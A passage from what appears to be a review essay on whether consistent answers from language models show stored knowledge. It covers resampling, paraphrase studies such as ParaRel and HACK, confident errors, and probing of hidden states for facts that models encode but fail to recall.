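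This result counts against majority voting, but agreement could still be useful evidence. For example, a model might always answer 50 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. On each of the other 50, it might give one answer 60% of the time, with the more common answer being right for half of those questions. A single sample and a majority vote would both average 75% overall, but all of the stable answers would be right, compared with only half of the unstable ones. The case for stability depends on this comparison between questions, whereas voting only compares answers to the same question.

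Some other findings are harder to reconcile with this view. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was 5.7%, compared with the 50% expected from flipping a coin. The models must have agreed heavily on wrong answers, although the set of questions was small. Across the study, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases, so a model's preferred answer can be stable even when it is wrong.

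Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models random strings of characters and had them choose between A, B, C and D. No option was correct, yet different models' choices were correlated, as strongly as 0.35 in some pairs. Although this measures agreement between models rather than the consistency of one model, it shows that models' choices can be systematic even when a question has no answer.

The researchers describe two-answer questions as the most favourable setting for voting, but the argument about scatter is weak there. A general tendency to say "yes" would be enough to make a model's answers stable, while no such tendency would lead it to name the same obscure town every time. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust stable answers to yes-or-no questions, but much less reason to distrust them when the question asks for a name or a date.

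Researchers still use agreement to decide when a model should answer. *Do I Really Know? (2026)* describes a method that takes one answer at temperature 0, samples several more at temperature 1, and returns the first answer only if at least half of the others support it. Otherwise the model abstains. The model that compares the answers is told to ignore whether they are correct.

Abstaining when a model's answers vary is a sensible precaution, but the model may still have the fact stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys? (2026)* examined facts that models had encoded but could not give directly. When allowed to think, models trained to reason before answering recovered 40–65% of these facts, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The questions needed no complex deduction, so the paper attributes most of the gain to better recall.

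All these experiments used models older than the strongest systems of late 2026. The SimpleQA result comes from models released in 2024. Stronger models could differ in how often they repeat wrong answers and how often they give inconsistent answers about facts they have stored.

### A predictor of correctness or proof of a stored fact

"Stable answers show knowledge" can mean that a stable answer is more likely to be correct, or that the model has stored the fact. Evidence from semantic entropy and SimpleQA supports the first claim for questions with a single right answer, because those experiments compared the models' answers with reference answers. They did not test where the answers came from.

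Like the model that names a country's largest city as its capital, a well-calibrated model can give stable, correct answers by inference. Asked for the native language of a little-known person with a Japanese name, it may answer "Japanese" every time, even if its training data never mentioned that person. The calibration argument therefore supports using stability to predict correctness, but it can't establish that the model has stored a particular fact.

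Other questions are much harder to answer through such inferences. For example, SimpleQA includes a question about the full name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. The answer is Akiko Kumahira. A model could hardly infer that name from the question, so a model that gives it has almost certainly stored the fact. But a single correct answer would be enough to show this, and 99 repetitions would add little. Repetition is most useful when nobody has checked the answer, and then it can only make the answer more likely to be correct, not prove it.

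## The case that knowledge must survive a change of wording

When someone asks a model a question 100 times in the same words, anything in the wording that pushes the model towards one answer does so every time. Suppose a model names the right town under two of ten sensible wordings of a question and the same wrong town under the other eight, always with high confidence. A researcher who happened to choose one of the two good wordings would see 100 correct answers, while one who chose any of the others would see 100 wrong ones. Neither would learn from more samples of the same prompt that the answer depended on the wording.

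Some researchers therefore think agreement under resampling is too easy a test. In their view, a model that knows a fact should give it in response to any fair question, just as a person who knows where Dante was born can answer both "Where was Dante born?" and "What was Dante's birthplace?". They look for agreement under rewording, where the model gives the same answer after they paraphrase, reformat or, in some studies, translate the question.

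### ParaRel

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues start from the idea that a language model might replace a database of facts. They point out that this is appealing largely because people could ask it questions in ordinary language instead of learning a query format. That only works if questions that mean the same thing get the same answer.

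To test this, they built ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations, such as "born in" and "capital of". They started with the one pattern per relation that Petroni and colleagues had used, added paraphrases from an earlier collection and from Wikipedia, and wrote more themselves, which gave each relation between eight and nine patterns on average. Annotators who checked a sample judged 95.5% of the patterns to be real paraphrases.

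The models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all far smaller than today's systems. They had to fill in the blank in sentences such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". The researchers let each model choose only among plausible answers, such as TV networks, which made the task easier.

ParaRel measures consistency by comparing patterns two at a time. A relation with n patterns has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs for which the model gives the same answer. Suppose a model answers "Amsterdam" to six of nine patterns and "Luxembourg" to the other three. Of the 36 pairs, 15 agree on Amsterdam and 3 on Luxembourg, so the score is 18 out of 36, or 50%. A model can therefore get a fairly low score even when it gives the same answer to most of the patterns.

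The best model, BERT-large, scored 61.1% overall, with 92% for capitals and 44% for owners. It correctly chose Amsterdam to complete "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___", about a Dutch statesman, but it chose Madagascar for "is native to ___" and Luxembourg for "is a ___-born person". Even among patterns that differed only in syntax, just 67.5% of pairs agreed.

How many facts BERT-large "knew" therefore depended heavily on the definition:

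| What counts as knowing a fact | Share of facts known |
|---|---|
| At least one pattern gets the right answer | 65.7% |
| Petroni and colleagues' template gets the right answer | 48.1% |
| Every pattern gets the right answer | 29.5% |

ParaRel also provides a rough estimate of how strongly agreement under rewording indicates knowledge. For facts that BERT-large got right with at least one pattern, 65.2% of pairs of patterns produced matching answers, compared with 48.1% for facts it got right with none. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so one matching pair was only weak evidence that the model had the fact. The true ratio may be somewhat higher, because a lucky guess from the short list of candidates was enough to put a fact in the first group. Agreement across all the patterns would be stronger evidence than agreement between two.

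A model can give perfectly consistent answers while knowing nothing about the subject of the question. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation. It scored 100% for consistency and 23.1% for accuracy.

They saw something similar when they tried to train BERT-base to be more consistent. Rewarding matching answers alongside its usual training raised consistency from 58.2% to 64.0% on relations it had not trained on, and accuracy rose slightly too. Rewarding matching answers without the usual training raised consistency to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. Rewording a question can expose a guess only if the guess depends on the phrasing.

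### Prompt multiplicity

Overall accuracy can hide this instability. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 open models of up to 30 billion parameters on eight sets of questions, varying the prompts in ways that should not matter. Each model's accuracy barely changed across prompts, but its answers to individual questions often differed. The researchers call this prompt multiplicity.

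Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% of the questions right on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, and its accuracy barely varied across prompts (standard deviation 0.4 percentage points). Yet it changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its answer on 31%. The four other models in the main comparison changed their answers on 50% to 56%.

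These percentages depend partly on the number of prompts, because the researchers count a question as inconsistent if any two prompts lead to different answers. Adding prompts can therefore raise the figure but not lower it. The researchers also use a pairwise measure like ParaRel's, and treat an answer as independent of the prompt if two randomly chosen prompts produce the same choice at least 80% of the time. On Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models typically answered 25–30% of questions correctly, but only 15–20% of their answers were both correct and independent of the prompt.

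Ganesh and colleagues avoid saying whether an inconsistent model knows the answer. They argue that conflicting answers serve a user equally badly whether the model is guessing or has the fact but can't reliably produce it. This is a good reason to measure agreement under rewording, even for someone who rejects such agreement as a definition of knowledge.

The researchers also examined four scores meant to flag false answers, including one adapted from SelfCheckGPT. For each model, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, then those of consistent answers and answers that depended on the prompt. With four scores and three datasets, there were 12 comparisons of each type. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. The researchers conclude that the scores detect consistency and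 not correctness.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Half of the comparisons showed a difference between right and wrong answers, and a significance test on averages doesn't measure how well a score sorts individual answers. The researchers acknowledge that the scores may have more predictive power than their test could detect. Semantic entropy also predicted correctness fairly well in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. But none of the four scores separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, where most errors were the same under every prompt, leaving little uncertainty for the scores to measure.

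### The order of the options

For Med-HALT, Ganesh and colleagues changed only the order of the answer options, not the options themselves or the wording of the question.

Option order matters because a model may favor a position or a letter. Suppose a model that doesn't know the answer nearly always chooses option A. As long as the options stay in the same order, its answers will be consistent and it will appear to know something. If someone shuffles the four options at random, it will give its original answer only about a quarter of the time. Shared preferences like this would help explain the correlated choices in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' experiment with random strings.

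Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared shuffling the answer options with other small edits on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions with four options. They looked at questions that a given test judged the model to know both before and after the edit. OLMo-2-7B kept its answer on 76–96% of these questions after extra spaces or typing errors were added, depending on the test, but on only 10–26% after the options were shuffled, no better than choosing at random. After shuffling, Llama-3.1-8B kept its answer on 70–82% and Mistral-7B on 53–73%.

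These results give a reason to discount stability on multiple-choice questions unless the experimenter has shuffled the options.

### Tests for missing knowledge

Zhao and colleagues mainly ask whether we can trust six methods that researchers use to decide what a model doesn't know. Two set a threshold on the model's confidence, measured by token probability or by asking the model for a percentage. A third trains a classifier on the model's hidden states. The other three ask the model to review its answer, ask it whether it needs more information, or add "none of the above" to the options.

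A small edit doesn't change what a model has learned, so a sound method should reach the same judgement before and after it. To check this, the researchers computed two overlaps. The first is the number of questions the method judged known both times, divided by the number it judged known at least once. The second is the same ratio for questions judged unknown. They took the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either overlap is low.

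This score ranged from 0.27 to 0.86 across the six methods and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters when the changes were extra spaces, typing errors and shuffled options. Adding one worked example to the prompt produced a wider range, from 0.04 to 0.97. Some methods were less consistent on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than on versions with 1 or 3 billion.

The score of 0.27 makes the method look less consistent than it was. It comes from the "none of the above" method on OLMo with shuffled options, where the overlap was 0.91 for questions judged known and 0.16 for those judged unknown. The method reached the same judgement on 91% of all questions, but it judged very few unknown and mostly picked different ones the second time. That is still a serious failure for someone who wants to find the gaps in a model's knowledge.

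Different methods also disagreed. On HellaSwag, a set of everyday common-sense questions, the "none of the above" method and the stated-percentage method agreed on whether Mistral-7B knew the answer only 7% of the time. On MMLU, they agreed 54% of the time. A claim that a model does or doesn't know something can therefore depend as much on the method as on the model.

### What happens to stable facts when the prompt changes

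*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether agreement under resampling predicts agreement under other prompts because, unlike the studies above, it started with facts that a model reliably gets right. It used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

They first asked each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. One answer came from greedy decoding and five from sampling at temperature 0.5. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference answer, and as unknown if none did. Each model got all six right on about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions and just under a third of those in Natural Questions. Fewer than 6% of the questions fell in between, so at this temperature the models nearly always answered a question correctly every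 time or incorrectly every time.

The researchers then put different text in front of the known questions, in four styles:

- instructions to be accurate and truthful;
- a persona, such as a hesitant person who needs help;
- a story in which Alice and Bob take a hard test, Bob is the weaker student and needs only half marks, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes;
- realistic prompts, including requests for help and careful instructions of the type that prompt-writing guides recommend.

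The table gives the share of known facts that each model then got wrong under the realistic prompts and the Alice and Bob story.

| Model | TriviaQA, realistic | TriviaQA, Alice and Bob | Natural Questions, realistic | Natural Questions, Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 12.3% |

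Results for the other two styles were similar, and the share of facts lost ranged from just under 4% to 14% overall. So at least 86% of the facts survived any one style of prompt, and on TriviaQA about 94% or more did. A model that gave six right answers to one prompt would usually give the right answer to another.

Even harmless prompts made the models change some correct answers to wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. Under a similar instruction, Mistral-7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. The Alice and Bob story, which contains spelling mistakes and invites the model to do badly, raised the error rate by at most about three percentage points over the realistic prompts.

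The share of facts that fail under at least one prompt must be higher than these figures, because different prompts broke different facts. Of the facts that failed under either of two prompt styles for the same model, only 29–47% failed under both. If two styles each broke 5% of the known facts with an overlap of 40%, about 7% would fail at least once, and more styles would add to this.

The changed prompts contained one worked example instead of three, so the missing examples, rather than the new text, may have caused some of the errors. Simhi and colleagues also changed the context but not the wording of the questions, which makes their test milder than ParaRel's. Paraphrasing the questions as well might have caused more errors.

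### Confident errors on known facts

If the model's confidence had dropped whenever a new prompt caused an error, a confidence measure would have caught the errors. Simhi and colleagues tested three such measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of both. This threshold is stricter than one set on the natural mix, in which right answers are far more common.

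Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were still above the confidence threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These confident errors are rare, making up at most about 6% of the known facts even if the highest error rate (14%) is combined with the highest share of confident errors (43%). But they would most badly mislead someone relying on confidence, because the model can give the right answer under another prompt and gives no sign of doubt about the wrong one.

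These errors seem too consistent to be random noise. Between pairs of realistic prompt styles on Natural Questions, the confident errors overlapped by 13–41%, depending on the model and measure, compared with 4–14% for random selections of errors of the same size. The researchers also found that confidence was a poorer guide in post-trained models. About 20% of errors by the base version of Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of errors by the post-trained version had a probability of at least 0.9.

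An earlier paper from the same project, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), put the share of confident errors at 10–40%, using the Alice and Bob story and a prompt in the voice of a child with a school project. The realistic prompts in *HACK* don't give the model a weak student to imitate, yet they still produce confident errors. This largely answers the objection that a model continuing the Alice and Bob story may be imitating such a student, which would make its wrong answers weak evidence of what it knows. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also found that Gemma-2-27B was about as confident in its errors as Gemma-2-9B, a model a third of its size, or slightly more so.

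### How many wordings have to succeed

A rule that requires the right answer under every wording would exclude facts that a model nearly always gets right, but a rule that requires only one success would count facts that it nearly always gets wrong. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, and tried up to 30 paraphrases of each, along with different instructions and sampling settings. They used the one-success rule, treating the knowledge as accessible if any attempt produced the right answer.

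With ten paraphrases and instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of the wrongly answered questions passed this test. Another 36% failed every time without the model admitting uncertainty. The researchers call this group "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use the word for almost the opposite, errors that change from one attempt to the next.

The models could answer correctly about most of the accessible facts under only a few wordings. For the median question in this group, Gemma was right on 17% of the 30 paraphrases (about five) and Llama on 13% (about four). A strict rule would count all of these facts as unknown, and a majority vote would count most of them as unknown.

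Luck could explain some of the successes. If a model had a 5% chance of guessing the right answer under each wording, and the guesses were independent, it would succeed at least once in 30 attempts about 79% of the time. To check that their paraphrases did not leak the answer, Kim and colleagues measured how much each one changed the probability the model gave to the right answer. On average the change was close to zero, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses.

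*KScope* avoids a single cut-off by sorting a model's knowledge of a question into five statuses: consistent correct, conflicting correct, absent, conflicting wrong and consistent wrong. "Conflicting" means the model favours more than one answer. Many of Kim and colleagues' accessible facts would be hard to describe as simply known or unknown, so a graded scheme like this suits them better.

### Does agreement define knowledge or measure it?

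If knowing a fact means meeting *HACK*'s rule of six right answers out of six, then stable right answers show knowledge by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Requiring agreement across 30 paraphrases would be a harder test, but it would be circular in the same way.

Simhi and colleagues recognised that their categories needed independent support, and looked for it by steering the model, which means adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs. They averaged the hidden states from right answers to get F and those from wrong answers to get H, then changed the hidden state E to E + α(F − H), where α sets the strength. They did this at 48 of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens.

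The steering vector is an average over many questions, so it shouldn't contain the answer to any particular one. The researchers argue that if steering turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model must already have had the information. Steering should therefore correct wrong answers about facts the model knows, but not about facts it lacks.

On TriviaQA, steering corrected about 13–21% of errors on facts counted as known and about 5–7% of errors on facts counted as unknown. The gap appeared in all three models and under all four prompt styles.

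This is evidence that six-out-of-six agreement reflects something about the model's internal state. If the rule had sorted questions arbitrarily, steering should have worked equally well on both groups. But steering failed on about four-fifths or more of the errors on known facts, so its failure on any one fact is very weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. Its successes on facts the rule classed as unknown suggest either that the rule missed some knowledge or that steering sometimes produces the right answer by luck. The researchers also computed a separate steering vector for each group, so the two groups did not receive exactly the same treatment.

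A more basic reason for caution is that the researchers selected the known facts because the right answer was highly probable under another prompt. It was probably still among the leading candidates under the new one, so a small adjustment could make it the top answer again. For an unknown fact, the right answer may have started much lower. The gap in correction rates would then show that the right answers to known facts were more probable to begin with. That could be because the model had stored the fact, or because it could infer the answer, such as someone's native language from their name.

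Kim and colleagues tested existing methods for correcting errors, which were given only the original question and none of the paraphrases. The methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the errors they flagged when at least one paraphrase had produced the right answer, and 3.9% when none had. As with steering, the difference shows that the categories predict something beyond the answers that define them, but it doesn't settle whether the model had stored the fact. For that, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the model's answers, such as whether the fact was in its training text.

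### Misunderstood questions

People who doubt the rewording test can reply that a model may answer a paraphrase wrongly because it misunderstood the question. Kim and colleagues mention a well-known example from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" because they don't notice the wrong name, although they still know that Noah built the ark.

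Some of ParaRel's inconsistencies seem to come from how a model handles a particular phrase. English speakers use "native to" mostly of plants and animals, so a model might complete "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" with "Madagascar". This mistake is better evidence of how BERT-large handles the phrase than of whether it has stored Pauw's birthplace. Other inconsistencies may come from poor paraphrases. Ganesh and colleagues used a program to reword the items in one of their datasets, Wiki-FACTOR, and did not check that the new versions kept the original meaning. Models changed their answers on roughly 40% of those items, and some of the changes may have been appropriate.

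The reply is weaker against *HACK*, because there the question stayed the same. Gemma-2-9B called a solid with five flat faces a "pentahedron", but switched to "pentagon" when told to give correct and factual information. That instruction leaves little room for misunderstanding. A more natural explanation is that the model had the answer, but the new context made a related word more probable.

Researchers can sometimes tell the two explanations apart by trying the same wording on other subjects. If "is native to" produces wrong answers for most people whose birthplaces the model gives correctly with other wordings, the phrase is probably the problem. If it works for most of them but fails for Pauw, the model probably knows that particular fact only weakly.

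Consistent success under rewording is therefore more informative than an occasional failure. If a model gives the same obscure right answer to ten quite different wordings, neither misunderstanding nor a quirk of one prompt can explain it. If it fails on one of the ten, it may still know the fact, because several other things could explain the failure. This is a reason to treat occasional failures leniently, as long as researchers decide which wordings are fair before they see the answers. Otherwise they could dismiss every failure as a bad question. Some cases will remain disputed. For instance, asking who was born in Florence uses the same fact about Dante in reverse, and it is unclear whether that is a rewording or a different question.

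## The case that knowledge lies in internal states

Resampling and rewording both test a model through its answers, but an answer depends on the prompt and the sampling procedure as well as on what the model has learned. The same model can repeat one answer under greedy decoding and give different answers under sampling, without any change to the model itself. Some researchers therefore look for knowledge in the model's internal states. They hold that answers are only one product of what a model stores, and that we can't determine what it stores from whether its answers are consistent.

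### Two accounts of knowing

On a representational account, a model knows a fact if it holds information about that fact in a form its computations can use. Its answers are evidence of this state, but sometimes poor evidence. The account appeals to anyone trying to explain errors. If a model names the wrong manufacturer of a bus, the right name may be missing from its parameters, or it may be stored there but the model assigns a higher probability to another name. More training data might fix the first problem but do little for the second.

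On a dispositional account, to know a fact is to be able to answer correctly and act appropriately when the fact matters, and no further internal condition is needed. People usually attribute knowledge to each other this way. We can say that a neighbour knows the bus timetable without examining her brain, because she turns up on time and can tell us when the next bus leaves.

On the dispositional account, a model can know a fact despite giving a wrong answer, or even a scattered set of answers, if it does well in most other suitable circumstances. Similarly, a wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, and someone who forgets a colleague's name at a party may still know it if it comes back to them on the way home.

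The dispositional account also avoids a problem with the representational account. If any recoverable trace of a fact counts as knowledge, a locked archive knows everything in its files. A defender of the representational account can reply that the model itself must be able to use the information, but what the model can do with it is a question about the model's dispositions. The two accounts conflict most clearly over facts that a model seems to hold internally but almost never states.

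### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts of this kind, which they call hidden knowledge. They needed one measure that would work for both a model's outputs and its hidden states, so they defined knowledge as the ability to rank answers. They collect plausible right and wrong answers to a question, score each one by some method, and pair every right answer with every wrong one. The degree of knowledge, K, is then:

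K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

If K is 1, the researchers say the model knows the fact perfectly according to that scoring method. K resembles AUROC but is calculated separately for each question. A score that only separated easy questions from hard ones could have a good AUROC across a dataset without helping to pick the right answer to any given question.

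External scoring methods may use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. Their internal method was a linear probe, which used the model's hidden state for a question and a candidate answer to estimate how likely the answer was to be correct. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

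One example from the study is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. For Gemma-2-9B, the list had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe score |
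|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly (K)** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma is more likely to generate "Volvo" than three of the wrong answers, but less likely to generate it than "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" is the least likely answer of all. When Gemma checks the answers, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. Someone who sampled answers to this question would see "BMW" about three-quarters of the time and would have little reason to suspect that the model had any information pointing to Volvo Buses.

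The example also shows how little "perfect" knowledge can require. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, and "Volvo" scored only slightly higher than "BMW Group" (0.080 to 0.065). K depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are.

The full study covered the post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 test questions for each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers chose these relations because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. They left out capitals because there are only about 200.

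For each question, they took one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and had another language model mark the answers against a reference. For 64% of questions, the tested model had not produced the reference answer, so they added it to the list.

The probe gave a higher average K than the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and the average relative gap was 40%. A 40% gap would mean, for example, that the probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly and the best external method ranked 50% correctly. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

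Asking the model to check an answer was always the best external method. In Llama it came much closer to the probe than the generation probabilities did. Llama can therefore recognise much of what it fails to generate when it is asked to check the right answer. A dispositional account can count this as knowledge too, because recognising a correct answer is something the model can do.

### Right answers missing from 1,000 samples

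For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the model never generated the reference answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate. Gekhman and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which a question passed only if no correct answer appeared in any wording, the reference answer had a probability below 1%, and the probe's ranking was perfect. On average, 7.2% of questions passed.

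The researchers' counts imply that each model gave, on average, more than 200 different answers to each question about spouses, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

A thousand failed samples don't prove that the model could never give the answer. An answer with a probability of 0.1% would be missing from 1,000 samples about 37% of the time. But nobody who relies on repeated sampling would find it in practice, and no rule based on agreement among samples could select it.

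The researchers also used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers. This raised average accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding and 22.0% for a majority vote. When they added the missing reference answers to the list, accuracy rose to 32.0%. A developer could not achieve that figure, because someone has to supply the right answer, but it gives an idea of how much accuracy the models lose by failing to generate answers that the probe would pick.

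Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe, rising only from 22.7% to 23.7%. A probe can rank many more pairs correctly without moving the right answer to the top of the list. So a large gap in K doesn't mean a developer could get the model to state many more facts.

### Does the probe supply the knowledge?

One objection is that the knowledge comes from the probe, not the model. The researchers trained the probe on right and wrong answers to 2,000 questions, so it might have learned facts, or ways of guessing them, that the model lacks.

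To prevent this, they removed test questions from the training set. In questions about marriage, the same person can be the subject of one question and the answer to another, so they also made sure that no subject of a training question was an answer in the test set, or vice versa. The probe was a simple linear classifier, and halving its training set barely changed its performance.

They also chose the training examples carefully. If they had invented wrong answers, the model would have assigned most of them a low probability, and the probe could have learned to detect improbable answers instead of wrong ones. If they had used the model's ordinary right and wrong answers, most of the right ones would have come from questions whose answers it knew, and most of the wrong ones from questions whose answers it didn't. The probe might then have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer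 to a question, which doesn't help to choose between answers to the same question.

Gekhman and colleagues therefore used only questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. They paired each right answer with a wrong one that the same model gave at a temperature of 2. But they did not test whether the other approaches would have gone wrong.

These controls make it very unlikely that the probe memorised the answers to the test questions, but they do less to rule out its use of general rules of thumb. Married couples often share a surname, and both right answers in the B58 example share a word with the question, so a probe that had learned to favour such overlaps would sometimes score right answers highly without detecting any knowledge of the fact. The probe may also have learned to give neatly written names higher scores, because the right answers in its training data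 matched the reference text exactly, whereas high-temperature sampling tends to produce odd strings. This would raise the scores of the reference answers that the researchers added by hand.

I doubt shortcuts explain the whole gap, because the model itself generated the wrong candidates in the test at a normal temperature, and many of them were presumably neat, plausible names too. But shortcuts could account for some of the 7.2%, which depends entirely on the probe ranking one added answer first.

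The study also used a single wording of each question, although the researchers define a model's knowledge of a fact as the average K over all paraphrases. The results therefore can't show whether a model would have stated a hidden fact if the question had been worded differently. Kim and colleagues found that many wrong answers became right under at least one of 30 paraphrases, which suggests that models would have stated some of these hidden facts.

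### Facts that are stored but not recalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* approaches the problem using only the models' behaviour. The title compares a fact the model never stored to an empty shelf, and one it stored but can't reach to a lost key. The researchers didn't need access to hidden states, so they could include commercial models. They tested 13 models: four from Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, five from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 series, and four sizes of the open-weight Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

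The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It tests whether a model has encoded a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, formed by three former members of Friends Again "along with bassist", and the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. In one version of the task, the model completes the sentence, and in another it answers a question about the passage. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses are right in either version. The reasoning is that a model should produce a stored fact most easily in the setting where it learned it.

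To test whether the model knows the fact, the researchers remove the passage and ask four questions. They ask for the bassist twice, once in wording close to the source and once more casually, and ask for the band in the same two ways. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it is right more than half the time on all four questions. This treats the reversed question as a test of the same fact, which is one answer to the question about Dante and Florence. The researchers collect eight responses per question at temperature 1, both with and without thinking, which is intermediate text that the model generates before its answer.

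Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking. By this measure, most of their failures involved facts they had encoded. Smaller models encoded far fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded was 85% for the smallest model and 23% for the largest. As the models grew, recall failures made up more of their total failures. Recall failures peaked at 40% without thinking and 33% with thinking.

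Facts from little-visited Wikipedia pages were especially hard to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least popular fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most popular fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of those from the least popular pages and 84.6% of those from the most popular.

Models had similar trouble with reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. But when the researchers offered four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The models could recognise answers that they could not produce, which matches Gekhman and colleagues' finding that models are better at checking an answer than generating it.

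Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for facts from unpopular pages and 11.3 points for those from popular ones. In GPT-5, it raised recall by 19 points for reversed questions and 12 for direct ones, narrowing the gap from nine points to two. Across the strongest models, 10–20% of facts were available only with thinking.

In the models trained to reason, thinking increased the share of right answers to the same question. More varied answers alone would not explain this, because they would only make it more likely that at least one of the eight was right by chance. A model can therefore answer unreliably about a fact without thinking and reliably with it, using the same parameters. This is good evidence that scattered answers do not prove the fact is missing.

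The size of the recall gap depends partly on how "encoded" and "unknown" are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as unknown if it fails any of four questions. A model that passed each of the four questions 93% of the time, independently, would pass all four only about 75% of the time. The encoding test may also overstate what a model has stored, because the passages average 116 words and may help it guess. The researchers tried to limit this by choosing answers that are hard to guess from the text and by not allowing thinking in the encoding test.

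*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also reports no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. The tests compared the overall distribution of scores under the two wordings, so this result is compatible with the evidence that rewording changes answers. Ganesh and colleagues found that overall accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change.

A supporter of the dispositional account could accept all these results, because "encoded" here just means that the model produces the fact in the right context. The researchers suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts that only some prompts bring out.

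### Stable answers and the states behind them

The converse question is whether a model that keeps answering correctly has something equally stable inside it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, using 16 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Gemma-3 and Llama families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their benchmark has 2,592 facts, 1,819 maths problems and 76,766 prompts in total.

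The researchers took one greedy answer per prompt from each model and read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began. Resampling could not have revealed any instability in that state, because an identical prompt produces the same state on every run, apart from tiny numerical differences. The researchers therefore varied the prompt by paraphrasing the question, changing its format, adding context or translating it.

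Their main measure, latent state stability, measures how far the model's internal state for a fact moves when the prompt changes. They first convert the states from different layers to a common space and average them for each type of prompt. They then isolate the drift for each fact by removing any shift that a type of prompt causes across all facts. Translation, for instance, moves every state in a similar way.

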